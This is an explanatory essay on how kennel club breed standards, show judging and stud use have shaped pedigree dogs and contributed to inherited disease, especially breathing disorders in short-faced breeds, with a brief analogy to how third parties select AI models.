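# Kennel club breed standards and selection by intermediaries, in dogs and in AI

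## Who decides which dogs are bred

A pedigree dog is one whose ancestors appear in the records of a kennel club, an organisation that registers dogs, licenses dog shows and publishes a description of the ideal animal for every breed it recognises. Breeders choose which dogs mate. Their choices, and those of breeders who lived long before kennel clubs existed, have produced animals as different as the borzoi and the pug. They have also left some breeds with bodies that work badly, such as bulldogs that struggle to breathe and big dogs with loose hip joints. *A healthier future for pedigree dogs* (2009), the report of an inquiry by the British parliamentary animal welfare group APGAW, concludes that there is no doubt many pedigree dogs have serious health and welfare problems, though the inquiry could not establish what percentage. The dogs that have these problems, and usually the owners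 who pay to treat them, had no part in choosing the parents. The question here is how far that separation explains the harm.

### Darwin's two kinds of selection

Breeders let some animals reproduce and not others, and over generations the population shifts towards the animals they chose. Biologists call this artificial selection, and Charles Darwin devoted much of the first chapter of *The Origin of Species* (1859) to it. Breeders work with differences that arise naturally. In Darwin's words, "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". He noted that this adapts animals to "man's use or fancy" and not to their own good.

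Breeding dogs for use is different from breeding them for looks, though, because the work tests the dog's body. Someone who breeds a greyhound or a sheepdog that cannot run will soon find out, while a dog kept for its looks faces no such test unless somebody adds one.

Darwin also divided human selection by the breeder's intent. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on variation under domestication, he defined methodical selection as the work of someone who "systematically endeavours to modify a breed according to some predetermined standard". Unconscious selection happens when people keep the animals they value most and get rid of the rest, with no thought of changing the breed. His example in *The Origin of Species* was the owner of pointers, gundogs that freeze to show where game is hiding. The owner gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own. He doesn't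 expect to alter the breed, but over centuries such owners do. Darwin thought the King Charles spaniel had changed a good deal in this way since the king's day.

Darwin admitted that unconscious selection, in which owners simply breed from their best dogs, shades into methodical selection, in which breeders work toward a predetermined standard. The distinction still matters because it affects who chooses and who lives with the results, a point Darwin did not dwell on. The pointer owner goes shooting with the dogs he breeds, so he suffers from his own bad choices. Once there is a predetermined standard, somebody who will never keep the dog can write it, and somebody else can apply it. It may also take an expert to see what the standard rewards. Celebrated breeders showed Darwin animals that all looked alike to him and explained why they were pairing particular ones.

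In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the distinction between artificial and natural selection as a false dichotomy left over from Darwin's analogy. They point out that between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and they are right that most dogs choose their own mates. The older picture, in which a person decides each mating, is nearly accurate for the minority that are pedigree dogs.

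### From work to looks

Before the nineteenth century people sorted dogs loosely, into types they thought of as blurring into one another. In 1576 the physician John Caius counted seventeen "sorts", including hunting beasts and a "mongrels and rascal sort", according to *Little Monstrosities*, a London Review of Books review of the historian Michael Worboys's work on Victorian dog breeders. In the early nineteenth century a loose fraternity of mostly working-class enthusiasts, called the Fancy, staged dogfights and ratting matches in pubs, as well as canine beauty contests.

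Parliament outlawed part of that trade in 1835. Under the *Cruelty to Animals Act*, anyone who kept a place for baiting or fighting bulls, bears, badgers or dogs faced a fine of between ten shillings and five pounds for each day of use. Fights continued in secret, but bulldogs no longer had a legal purpose. As beauty contests took over, middle- and upper-class observers complained that the breed was becoming exaggerated and "artificial", with a flattened face and a jutting jaw, according to the London Review of Books. If they were right, the change began in pub contests, before any kennel club existed.

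The first modern dog show took place in Newcastle in June 1859. *June 1859/December 1860* (Howell, 2017) describes it as a small addition to an agricultural show, with 60 dogs, all pointers and setters. The chairman of the judges was a local gunsmith, and the prizes were shotguns from his own works. Birmingham followed in 1860 with a show that included non-sporting breeds and became an annual event. A London show in 1862 drew more than 60,000 paying visitors. In 1865 John Henry Walsh, who wrote about dogs under the name Stonehenge, drew up a system for classifying the pointer. Three historians call a pointer named Major "the first modern dog" because of this system. The pointer, which Darwin had used to illustrate unconscious selection, thus acquired a predetermined standard within six years of the Newcastle show.

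Dog shows needed rules, and disputes over them were bitter. Sewallis Shirley and twelve other men founded the Kennel Club in April 1873 to provide a consistent set, and 975 dogs were entered in its first show, at the Crystal Palace that June. The club says it produced a stud book the next year, with pedigrees and results going back to 1859. It introduced rules for the title of champion in 1877. It later disqualified blind, deaf and lame dogs, and by the end of the century it had barred dogs with cropped ears from its shows, so it always paid some attention to health and welfare. Howell notes that the club recognised about 40 breeds in 1875 and now recognises more than 200. Vet Times (2025) reported that it relaunched as the Royal Kennel Club in November 2025.

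Other countries copied the model. Twelve delegates from dog clubs met in Philadelphia in September 1884 and founded the American Kennel Club, which still calls itself a "Club of Clubs". In 1911 clubs from Germany, Austria, Belgium, France and the Netherlands created the Fédération Cynologique Internationale (FCI). It collapsed in the First World War, and the French and Belgian clubs revived it in 1921. The March 2026 version of the FCI's *Presentation of our organisation* lists 101 members and contract partners and 364 breeds. Each breed is the "property" of one country, whose national club writes the description that judges across the federation use.

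### The chain from breed club to dog

A selector decides which variants reproduce or get copied and which disappear. The end user lives with the result, and in this case is the dog's owner. An intermediary is a selector who stands between the producer and the end user and is little affected by a bad choice. Breeders are the producers. They also select, but other people decide much of what they select for.

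A breed standard is a kennel club's written description of the ideal dog of a breed. In the United States, the breed's national "parent club" drafts it, and the American Kennel Club approves only one such club for each breed. Under the by-laws quoted in the American Kennel Club's *Guidelines for Writing Breed Standards* (2024), the parent club defines the breed's "true type", and its definition becomes the "sole standard" for breeding and judging once the kennel club's board agrees. To revise a standard, a committee drafts the change, kennel club staff comment on it, the public has 60 days to respond, the members vote, and the board approves the final wording. After that, nobody may revise the standard for five years.

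The breed club gains authority over what counts as a good dog and risks little if its ideal proves unhealthy. Its members may well risk more by correcting the standard, because those who breed own dogs that fit the current one, and a change could make those dogs worth less. People who own a dog of the breed but have not joined the club get no vote.

Breed standards describe shape in great detail. The American format has ten headings, from general appearance to temperament, with twelve sub-headings for the head alone, including the lips, the flews (the hanging part of the upper lip) and the planes of the muzzle and skull. Health has no heading of its own, though the American Kennel Club tells writers that everything in a standard should relate form to function. It also tells them to describe the position of the teeth rather than the jaws, because judges will examine the teeth. This is sensible,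 and it means that clubs fit their description of the ideal dog to what a person can check in a show ring.

The kennel club approves standards, licenses shows and keeps the stud books. Most stud books are closed, meaning the club admits only dogs whose parents are already registered in the same breed. The club therefore decides which animals can be parents of pedigree dogs. Registration certifies ancestry but not health, and the American Kennel Club does not require health tests before it registers a litter. Kennel clubs get part of their income from registration and show fees, which gives them a reason to avoid losing breeders. APGAW told the British club to decide whether its main purpose was registering dogs or protecting their health.

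A kennel club can lose public trust, as the British Kennel Club found in 2008 when the BBC documentary *Pedigree Dogs Exposed* set off a parliamentary inquiry. It can also lose breed clubs, which may leave and set up their own registers if it pushes them too hard. The American Kennel Club answers to its member clubs. It says that more than 500 of them send delegates, who alone make the show rules and elect the thirteen directors. Individual owners cannot join.

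At a conformation show, which assesses dogs' physical shape and proportions, the judge handles each dog, watches it move, and ranks it by how closely it matches its breed standard. In 1951 the American Kennel Club limited its judges to 20 dogs an hour, or three minutes a dog. Accusations of bribery and bias were common at Victorian shows. In 1880 a breeder sued two papers for libel over a prize bloodhound, and thirteen expert witnesses had to consider whether the dog was "slack loined". Judges can gain or lose standing among breeders, but nobody holds them accountable for how well a winner's puppies breathe five years later.

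Breeders decide which male mates with which female. Prizes help them sell puppies and hire out their males for stud, and prize-winning dogs were already status symbols and tradeable commodities in Victorian Britain. How much show wins change a breed depends on genetics and on how often breeders use the winners. APGAW's inquiry found no limit on how many litters one male could sire. Unlike judges, breeders bear some of the harm directly, in stillborn puppies and vets' bills. But the inquiry acknowledged that a conscientious breeder who pays for health tests could lose sales to a less scrupulous one selling the same breed for less.

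The seller is often the breeder, but may be a dealer or a pet shop. In Victorian times, the dealer Bill George sold mastiffs from his "Canine Castle" and supplied dogs to European royalty. A seller decides which puppies to stock and how much to tell the customer about the parents. The seller's main risk is having to give a refund. Several American states have "puppy lemon laws" that let a buyer return a dog with an undisclosed genetic disease for a refund, or make the breeder pay for treatment.

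By the time buyers choose a breed, a seller and a puppy, the mating has happened. Their money still influences which litters breeders plan next. Whether that makes buyers partly to blame depends on what they know and want. They gain a companion and take on the bills and worry for the rest of its life.

Vets see the consequences of breeding decisions in individual patients and earn fees for treating them. They influence which dogs are bred only when a breeder asks for their advice and takes it, and a vet who tells a breeder to stop using a favourite dog may lose the client. APGAW wanted to involve vets earlier, with a check for hereditary disease before any dog is used for breeding.

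Dogs don't choose how they are bred, but they have to live in the bodies that result. When the inquiry reported, the law gave them little protection from harmful breeding. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covered animals only from birth, so it was hard to treat a mating likely to produce sick puppies as an offence against the puppies.

### Who chooses and who pays

The claim that those who select dogs do not bear the consequences fits breed clubs, kennel clubs and judges well. It fits breeders less well, because they keep dogs themselves and the same person may hold several of these positions. John Henry Salter, an Essex doctor, judged at shows in Britain and abroad and became vice-president of the Kennel Club in 1899. He also bred 2,123 dogs and owned 2,696, by the count in his diaries, so he knew the consequences firsthand. APGAW also found that some breed clubs put health first, which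 they would have little reason to do if they acted only on their own interests.

Another possible explanation is that intermediaries only supply what the public wants. Victorian fanciers already blamed women buyers and exhibitors for the tiny, fragile dogs they called "little monstrosities", and many breeders sell to pet owners without ever entering a ring. If the demand for flat faces comes from buyers, removing the judges would do little for the dogs. The claim therefore needs evidence, beyond a list of who pays, that success in the ring determines which dogs become parents, that the traits judges reward or overlook are the ones that cause disease, and that buyers could not easily have protected themselves.

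People who study AI are interested in breeding because developers of AI models work in a partly similar way. They train variants, keep those that score well and build on them, rather than writing out a model's behaviour line by line. Third parties also do much of the judging, including the operators of public leaderboards, the platforms that decide which model to offer, and the procurement officers who buy for a whole organisation. The people who use the system may have no say. Whether an AI model resembles a domesticated animal in any deeper sense is a separate question.

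## How winning at shows changes a breed

Judges rank the dogs in the ring by how well they match the wording of the breed standard. The owner of a winning male can then charge higher stud fees, the winner sires more puppies than other males, and breeders pick the next parents from among those puppies. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### Wording with a direction but no limit

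In *British Dogs*, Hugh Dalziel printed the standard that the Bulldog Club adopted in 1875, when he was its secretary. The club wanted a very large skull, "the larger the better", and a face "as short as possible". The distance from the eye to the tip of the nose was not to exceed the distance from the tip to the edge of the lower lip, which set a maximum length for the nose but no minimum. *The New Bulldog Club's Scale Of Marks For Judging Bulldogs By Points*, another old scheme, allotted 20 of its 100 marks to the skull, again "as large as possible", and 5 to symmetry and action together.

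Similar wording is still in force in the United States. The Bulldog Club of America's *AKC Bulldog Breed Standard*, in effect since August 2016, describes the face as "extremely short". The distance from the stop, the dent between the eyes, to the tip of the nose should be "as short as possible". Its scale of points gives 39 out of 100 to the head and 3 to gait. The Kennel Club's *Bulldog* (2025), the current British standard, describes the face as "relatively short" and sets a minimum length for the nose, where the old British standard set a maximum.

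As a safeguard, both the 1875 club and the American one added that no feature should be so prominent that the dog looks deformed. The 1875 club also ruled out anything that would "interfere with his powers of motion". But a judge has to decide by eye what looks deformed, and someone who sees short-faced dogs every week will probably accept more exaggerated features than a stranger would.

Weight is different because the clubs set a figure for it, whereas a breeder can't overshoot a standard that asks for a feature to be "as short as possible". In 1875 the ideal Bulldog weighed about 50 pounds. For males, the American standard is still about 50 pounds, and the British standard is 55. A breeder gains nothing by producing a 70-pound Bulldog, since it is further from the ideal than a 50-pound one.

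### Why ranking favours exaggeration

Show judges have to put one dog first. If they only passed or failed dogs, breeders would have no reason to shorten faces beyond the pass mark. Among Bulldogs that are otherwise equal, the one with the shortest face best fits "as short as possible", however short the average face already is. By the time that dog's puppies grow up, the average face is shorter, and the same wording favours a dog whose face is shorter still. Even "relatively short" may not stop this if judges compare a Bulldog with the others in the ring rather than with dogs in general.

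By Victorian times, a Pug almost had to have a double-curled tail to win at shows, according to *The Pug Part 5*, a chapter of Dalziel's handbook. The more tightly the tail curled, it said, "the more is thought of it". The Pug Dog Club of America's *AKC Pug Standard* still calls for a tail curled "as tightly as possible" and describes the double curl as "perfection". The Kennel Club considers a double curl "highly desirable". Yet Asher, Diesel and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Inherited defects in pedigree dogs* that breeds with screw or curly tails are prone to misshapen vertebrae and to spina bifida, a gap in the bone around the spinal cord. The British Pug club knew about the vertebrae and had recommended X-raying every dog before breeding. Asher and colleagues thought this laudable, but not enough to eliminate the disorder unless the standard changed.

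Sometimes the standard seems to have changed to match the dogs. In 1875 the Bulldog Club did not want a tail that was "screwed or deformed". The American standard now accepts a screwed tail, with bends that may be "abrupt and even knotty".

In *Prioritization of Appearance over Health and Temperament Is Detrimental to the Welfare*, Morel, Malineau and colleagues (2024) call a dog a hypertype if its features go beyond what the standard intends. They work for the pet-food company Royal Canin, and they argue that a balanced reading of a standard should not produce hypertypes. That is plausible for the Cavalier King Charles spaniel, whose domed head became popular in spite of its standard. It is hard to accept for the Bulldog, because a breeder who literally followed the words "as short as possible" in its standard would produce the extreme dog.

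In the early 1900s people within dog breeding were already complaining that certain show points of the Bulldog were "intensifying predispositions to disease", according to McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues (2026) in *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’*, a review of how extreme body shapes harm dogs. Ignorance therefore explains little of the harm. A breeder who agreed with the complaints and bred dogs with longer faces would have lost at shows to one who kept faces short. Surgery also weakens the incentive to breed healthier dogs. Asher and colleagues give the example of Shar Pei puppies, whose eyelids vets can routinely correct, which leaves less reason to breed dogs with normal eyelids.

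### From a ribbon to a litter

The owner of a female pays a stud fee to the owner of the male. A male can sire far more litters than a female can carry, so show results affect a breed mostly through males. *The challenges of pedigree dog health* (Farrell, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2015) describes how heavy use of one popular male leaves his genes over-represented in the breed, including any harmful ones he carries without showing signs of them.

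How many extra litters a title brings is the worst-documented step in the sequence, but it matters a good deal, as an invented example shows. In a hypothetical breed, the average muzzle ratio (the length of the muzzle divided by the length of the skull behind it) is 0.30. Nine males have exactly that ratio and sire one litter each. A tenth, the champion, has a ratio of 0.22 and sires nine litters. The ten males average 0.292, close to the breed average, but if each counts once for every litter he sires, the champion alone pulls the average down to 0.26.

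Geneticists predict what happens next with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average for a trait, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, minus the average for their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R, the response, is the change in the average from that generation to the next.

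Suppose that breeders in the invented breed choose mothers as strictly as fathers, so that the parents average 0.26. S is then 0.26 − 0.30, or −0.04. If h² is 0.6, the puppies keep 60 per cent of that difference, so R is 0.6 × −0.04, or −0.024, and the next generation averages 0.276. If breeders instead ignore the mothers' muzzles, the parents average 0.28 and the puppies 0.288.

The equation covers one generation. To change the breed further, breeders have to find parents more extreme than the new average, and h² may fall as they use up the inherited variation. If h² were zero, the judge's opinion would not affect the next generation, however many litters the champion sired.

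### Traits that come along unchosen

Selection on one trait also changes other traits that share genes with it. This is a correlated response, and its size per generation is:

CR = i · hx · hy · rG · σy

- CR is the change in the average of trait y when breeders select only on trait x.
- i is the intensity of selection: how far the chosen parents differ from the average on trait x, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of that trait.
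- hx and hy are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities.
- rG is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited influences on the two traits go together.
- σy is the standard deviation of trait y.

In the invented breed, let x be shortness of muzzle and y be difficulty in breathing. If breeders use roughly the shortest-muzzled fifth of dogs as parents, i is about 1.4. With heritabilities of 0.6 for x and 0.3 for y, and a genetic correlation of 0.5, CR is 1.4 × 0.775 × 0.548 × 0.5 × σy. Breathing difficulty therefore rises by about 0.3 standard deviations in one generation, although nobody selected for it.

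A breeder comparing one litter with the last would struggle to notice a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, but three such generations add up to about 0.9. If breathing difficulty follows a bell curve and 2.3 per cent of dogs originally needed treatment, about 13 per cent would need it after those three generations. These figures depend on the genetic correlation between muzzle length and breathing difficulty, which researchers have to measure in real dogs. If it were zero, breeders could keep shortening muzzles without making breathing worse.

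Two traits can be inherited together because one gene affects both, or because their genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to pass to the puppies as a pair. Morel and colleagues describe a likely case of the first kind in the Dalmatian. The gene MITF helps control the development of pigment cells, which colour the coat and which the inner ear needs to work. Dogs with extreme white coats are therefore more likely to be deaf.

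Dalmatians with patches (solid areas of colour) are less likely to be deaf, but the British standard that Asher and colleagues examined called patches "unacceptable". Judges who followed it rejected dogs that were more likely than average to hear. Asher and colleagues cite a 1997 survey by Wood and Lakhani, which found that 18.4 per cent of 22,873 British Dalmatians were deaf in one or both ears.

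### The ridgeback

In the Rhodesian ridgeback, the required feature and the disease have the same genetic cause. The feature is a ridge, a strip of hair along the spine that grows the opposite way to the rest of the coat. The American Kennel Club describes an ideal ridge as tapering and symmetrical, with two identical whorls, and acknowledges that it is now "purely aesthetic". The United Kennel Club, a separate American registry, disqualifies dogs without a ridge in its standard, *Rhodesian Ridgeback* (2014). Judges under such rules don't see ridgeless dogs in the ring, according to ShowSight Magazine's advice for judges.

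Morel and colleagues trace the ridge to mutations in three growth-factor genes. The same mutations make dogs prone to dermoid sinus, a tube of skin that forms before birth and runs inward from the back, in some dogs as far as the spinal cord. Asher and colleagues report that 5 to 6 per cent of ridgebacks have it. They also cite a suggestion that breeders could almost eliminate it by never mating two ridged dogs.

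That would require ridgeless mates, which can't win prizes, and would produce more ridgeless puppies, which can't win either. Judges couldn't solve the problem by favoring moderation, as they could with a Bulldog's face, because the risk comes with the genes that produce even a modest ridge.

### What old skulls show

Museum skulls of pedigree dogs allow a check on the theory. Drake and Klingenberg (2008), in *The pace of morphological change*, compared the shape of St Bernard skulls spanning nearly 120 years. The skulls had grown broader, and the palate and upper jaw had tilted relative to the rest of the skull. These changes matched the features the breed standard describes as desirable. They proceeded at a steady rate throughout the period and seemed to be continuing. Skull size showed no consistent trend, so the new shape was not a by-product of bigger heads.

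Results for other breeds are much weaker. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018), in *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, measured skulls from twelve kinds of dog and found statistically significant change only in the St Bernard. French bulldogs showed no significant change from 1933 to 1995. Wolves from around St Petersburg changed significantly on two measurements in 56 years, without any breeder choosing their mates.

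This is evidence against the claim that shows have reshaped every breed, but it is weaker than it looks. The study had 72 St Bernard skulls but only 7 to 30 for each of the other breeds, and a sample that small can easily miss a change. Most of the series also begin after 1930, when shows had been running for decades. Eight of the breeds had only three straight-line measurements, which cannot capture a domed forehead. Earlier researchers had used some of the same St Bernard skulls, though, so the St Bernard result does not independently confirm theirs.

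The fastest significant change in the St Bernard, in the angle of the snout, averaged 0.016 standard deviations per generation. The muzzle ratio in the invented example moves by 0.84 in one generation, about fifty times as fast. Real breeders select on many features at once, and many litters have no champion parent. The measured figure is probably somewhat low, because Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra assumed a new generation every 14.7 months and many dogs breed later than that. Still, harm to a second trait would normally build up far more slowly than in the example, though over the roughly 100 generations that the skulls covered, a change of 0.016 per generation adds up to more than one and a half standard deviations.

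Dated photographs of champions support the evidence from the St Bernard skulls. Farrell and colleagues compare old pictures with modern dogs and find that today's St Bernard has a sharper stop and today's Bull Terrier has a nose that bends further down. The Kennel Club's *Bull Terrier* standard describes a profile that "curves gently downwards", so breeders seem to have made a large change in response to mild wording. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra saw the same trend in their 17 Bull Terrier skulls, but it was not statistically significant.

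Two more recent papers report similar changes in other breeds. *That brachycephalic look*, a study of why short-faced breeds have faces like infants', reports that their muzzles appear to have become shorter over the past 50 to 100 years. *Premature closure of the caudal calvarial midline suture is associated with scaphocephaly*, a 2026 paper on Boxers, reports that the Boxer's face has shortened relative to its braincase since the breed began.

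Changes in a breed over time do not prove that shows caused them, since the public's taste may have changed too. Newfoundlands offer a hint that shows played a part, though the evidence comes from only eight skulls. English breeders selected for a domed skull, while Swiss standards were closer to a natural shape, and Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra found no doming in Swiss Newfoundlands over about a century.

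### Show lines and working lines

A better comparison would look at one breed under two kinds of selector, and German Shepherds come close to providing it. In *When Looks Go Before Health*, Megens told a veterinary conference that the breed has developed in two directions for about a hundred years. Show lines have a steeply sloping back and sharply angled hind legs, and often have orthopaedic trouble. Working lines, which breeders did not select for looks, have a straight back and less angled hind legs.

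Both lines belong to the same breed, so the breed's origins can't easily explain the split. But Megens gives no measurements, and who selects the dogs may not be the only difference between the lines, since police dogs and show dogs lead different lives. In a British study that Morel and colleagues cite, musculoskeletal disorders and inability to stand were the most common causes of death in German Shepherds, but the study did not examine what caused these conditions.

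Selection for work has also changed breeds. Morel and colleagues report genetic signs of selection for chasing and aggression in working German Shepherds compared with dogs from mainly pet lines. A dog bred for these traits can be miserable and hard to live with in an ordinary home. Racing greyhounds win prizes for speed, and breeders have produced faster dogs. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra found that winners of the English Greyhound Derby became significantly faster between 1929 and 2011.

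### How much disease goes with the standards

Asher and colleagues tried to count the disorders that come with the shapes breeders select. They took the 50 breeds with the most Kennel Club registrations in 2007 and searched three databases of inherited canine disorders, then the scientific literature on each breed. They sorted the disorders by what published experts said about their causes.

| Link with conformation | Disorders | Share |
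|---|---|---|
| Results directly from selection for a physical trait | 63 | 16% |
| Inherited, and made worse by a physical trait | 21 | 5% |
| Inherited, with no reported link to physical shape | 312 | 79% |
| Total | 396 | 100% |

Each of the 50 breeds had at least one physical feature that made it prone to a disorder. The miniature poodle had the most disorders in the first group, with 17, followed by the pug, the bulldog and the basset hound with 16 each. The German Shepherd had the most inherited disorders overall, with 77, but only 19 had any link to its shape.

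The method leans towards finding problems, because a breed stayed on the list if one publication reported that it was prone to a disorder, even when another found no such link. The number of disorders caused by shape did not rise significantly with a breed's registrations, as it might have if popular breeds looked worse simply because vets study them more.

A larger difficulty is that the table counts kinds of disorder, not sick dogs. Asher and colleagues found prevalence estimates for only 36 of the conditions linked to shape, and only 10 of those were specific to Britain. They scored the severity of each disorder from 0 to 4 on prognosis, treatment, complications and effect on behaviour, for a maximum of 16. Only five of the 84 disorders linked to shape mainly affect breathing, but the obstructed airway of short-faced dogs scores between 6 and 15. Dermoid sinus scores between 6 and 14.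 Entropion (inward-rolling eyelids) and similar eye disorders are usually milder, but far more common in some breeds. In one American eye registry, 58 per cent of the Shar Peis had entropion.

Some of the 84 disorders would remain after any sensible change to the standards, because a shape that causes one disorder can protect against another. Of the 20 breeds with the most elbow dysplasia, a malformation of the elbow joint, 15 weighed more than 30 kilograms. Only one breed that heavy was among the 20 with the most slipping kneecaps. Making a breed smaller could therefore reduce elbow dysplasia but increase slipping kneecaps.

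For the 312 disorders with no reported link to shape, Farrell and colleagues point instead to small breeding populations, inbreeding and the repeated use of popular sires. Show results may still contribute to these disorders, since winning a show title is one reason a sire becomes popular.

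## Short faces and blocked airways

Brachycephalic dogs, such as Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs, have shortened skulls and muzzles. When their airways are obstructed, vets call the condition brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). Judges reward short faces in these breeds, so the case against show breeding depends heavily on whether short faces cause the disease. If muzzle length also determines which dogs within a breed fall ill, nobody can make these breeds healthy without changing how they look.

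### Too much tissue in too little space

Breeders have shortened the bones of the face, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match. *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) describes how the tongue, the tonsils and the soft palate (the flap at the back of the roof of the mouth) crowd the remaining space and increasingly block the throat as the dog matures. The turbinates, scroll-shaped structures inside the nose, keep growing after the middle of the face has stopped, until their surfaces touch. Many short-faced dogs are also born with malformed nostrils, sometimes so narrow that the dog breathes almost continually through its mouth.

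A dog with a blocked airway has to suck harder to get enough air, and the suction does further damage. It pulls the tonsils and small pouches in the larynx into the airway (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*). In time the larynx may collapse. Surgeons have operated on dogs with BOAS since the 1940s, and many improve, but the outlook is poor once the collapse is advanced.

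Dogs cool themselves by panting, and even then most of the air they breathe in passes through the nose, so a dog with a blocked nose overheats easily and can die of heatstroke. In one study that Packer and colleagues cite, all the affected dogs snored, compared with 21 per cent of the unaffected ones. Some Bulldogs repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. Low pressure in the chest also makes dogs gag, regurgitate and vomit. Loose skin on a shortened face can roll the eyelids inward, and Pugs, with their bulging eyes, often get ulcers on the cornea. Bulldogs have had a reputation for difficult births since the late nineteenth century.

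### Grading a dog's breathing

Many owners think noisy breathing is normal in these breeds, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on what owners notice. In Respiratory Function Grading, an assessor listens to the dog's throat with a stethoscope, has the dog run for three minutes at a fast trot or quicker, and listens again. The assessor listens for stertor, a low snoring sound, and stridor, a high-pitched sound that often comes from a collapsing larynx.

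- Grade 0: no abnormal noise and no difficulty breathing.
- Grade 1: noise that can be heard only through the stethoscope.
- Grade 2: noise that can be heard without it.
- Grade 3: the dog cannot exercise properly or shows distress, such as gums turning blue.

Vets treat Grades 2 and 3 as clinical disease. Researchers checked the grades in Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs against a more objective method, in which sensors record pressure changes as the dog breathes in an airtight chamber. *Barometric whole-body plethysmography investigating breed-specific variations in dogs* describes the equipment, which is too expensive for routine use.

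The grades are useful but not exact. *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* (Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow, 2026) reports repeat results for 463 dogs, on average two to two and a half years apart. The grade stayed the same in 274 dogs, improved in 101 and worsened in 88. The grade also depended to some extent on who did the grading.

### How many dogs are affected

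The VetCompass programme collects anonymised records from ordinary veterinary practices in the UK. In *English Bulldogs in the UK*, O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues (2022) compared 2,662 Bulldogs with 22,039 other dogs from its 2016 records. After adjusting for age, sex, weight and other differences, they found that Bulldogs had 19 times the odds of a diagnosis of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), 38 times the odds of inflamed skin folds and 27 times the odds of a prolapsed gland of the third eyelid. Bulldogs had higher odds of 24 of the 43 common disorders examined and lower odds of six, including gum disease.

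The gap in breathing disease is even wider for Pugs. O'Neill, Sahota and colleagues (2022), in *Health of Pug dogs in the UK*, compared 4,308 Pugs with 21,835 other dogs and found that the Pugs had 54 times the odds of BOAS. Corneal ulcers affected 6.8 per cent of the Pugs in one year, compared with 0.7 per cent of the other dogs.

Yet vets had diagnosed BOAS in only 4.2 per cent of the Bulldogs and 6.6 per cent of the Pugs. These figures are almost certainly far too low. The breed standard calls for a lower jaw that juts forward, so presumably nearly every Bulldog has one, but vets recorded it in only 2.1 per cent. They seldom write down what they consider normal for the breed. If they overlook noisy breathing in the same way, the odds understate the true gap between these breeds and other dogs.

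Researchers who test dogs find much more disease. In *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, Liu, Troconis and colleagues (2017) put 51 per cent of Bulldogs, 59 per cent of French bulldogs and 65 per cent of Pugs in Grades 2 and 3. Ilska and colleagues found only 16 to 20 per cent in more than 4,000 gradings. Ilska works for the Royal Kennel Club, and the gradings came from owners who volunteered their dogs for a pre-breeding test. Owners whose dogs plainly struggle to breathe have little reason to volunteer. But some dogs in the earlier sample had come to a hospital because of their breathing, and 61 per cent of its Pugs were obese, compared with 17 per cent in the later sample. The true share among ordinary pets probably lies between the two sets of results, but that range is wide.

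The problem is old. O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues describe a 1962 survey by British small-animal vets in which Bulldogs accounted for 62.5 per cent of reported cases of an overlong soft palate. The breed made up 0.5 per cent of Kennel Club registrations that year.

### How long short-faced dogs live

In *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022) calculated life expectancy from 30,563 UK dogs that died between January 2016 and July 2020. The average was 11.2 years for all dogs, 7.7 for Pugs, 7.4 for Bulldogs and 4.5 for French Bulldogs.

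The French bulldog figure is misleading because the calculation used only dogs that had already died. If half the dogs in a breed die at 3 and half at 11, the true average is 7. But if the breed was almost unknown until eight years ago, nearly all the dogs that have died so far will have died at 3, and the average age at death will be close to 3.

French bulldogs were in much the same position. *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care* reports that their share of the puppies in VetCompass records rose from 0.02 per cent in 2003 to 1.46 per cent in 2013, and that their median age in 2013 was 1.3 years. A dog born in 2013 could have been no older than seven and a half when Teng and colleagues' data ended. Their tables contain another sign of the distortion. Remaining life expectancy fell below a year and a half at the same age in French bulldogs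 and Boxers, between 10 and 11, although the Boxer's life expectancy at birth was 10.0 years.

Estimates from other countries are higher, though still low for a small dog. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany*, based on a survey covering 574 dogs, gives 8.3 years and cites a Swiss figure of 7.7. *Investigating the Life Expectancy at Birth of Companion Dogs in Portugal*, which uses the national registry, gives 6.3 years, the lowest among the 20 most common foreign breeds there.

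The Pug figure is probably somewhat too low for the same reason. *Demography and health of Pugs under primary veterinary care in England* (O'Neill, Darwent and colleagues, 2016) found that Pugs rose from under 1 per cent of puppies before 2008 to 2.8 per cent in 2013. The Bulldog figure is easier to believe, because a Kennel Club survey in 2004, before the breed's recent boom, found a median age at death of just over six. These averages don't show how many of the lost years are due to breathing trouble.

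### Muzzle length across breeds

Researchers call the muzzle ratio from the earlier breeding example the craniofacial ratio. They divide the length of the muzzle, from the tip of the nose to the stop, by the length of the skull, measured over its curve from the stop to the bump at the back of the head. The invented breed averaged 0.30, but real Pugs have much flatter faces, with a ratio of around 0.1.

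Packer and colleagues measured 700 dogs of 97 breeds at a referral hospital and classed 70 as having brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). More than 80 per cent of dogs whose ratio of muzzle length to cranial length was below 0.1 were affected, and none with a ratio of 0.5 or more. They then examined 154 short-faced dogs outside the hospital, most of them from breeders, and found 59 affected. Predictions based on the two groups were almost identical. For a dog of no particular breed with a 20-centimetre neck, the predicted risk was about 69 per cent at a ratio of 0.1 and about 32 per cent at 0.2.

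Both methods of diagnosis could exaggerate the link with muzzle length. The researchers diagnosed half of the 70 hospital cases from narrow nostrils and owners' reports of breathing trouble. In the second group, a vet watched each dog before and after a five-minute walk and gave a yes-or-no opinion, and the vet could see how flat the dog's face was. These flaws could hardly produce a drop from over 80 per cent to zero.

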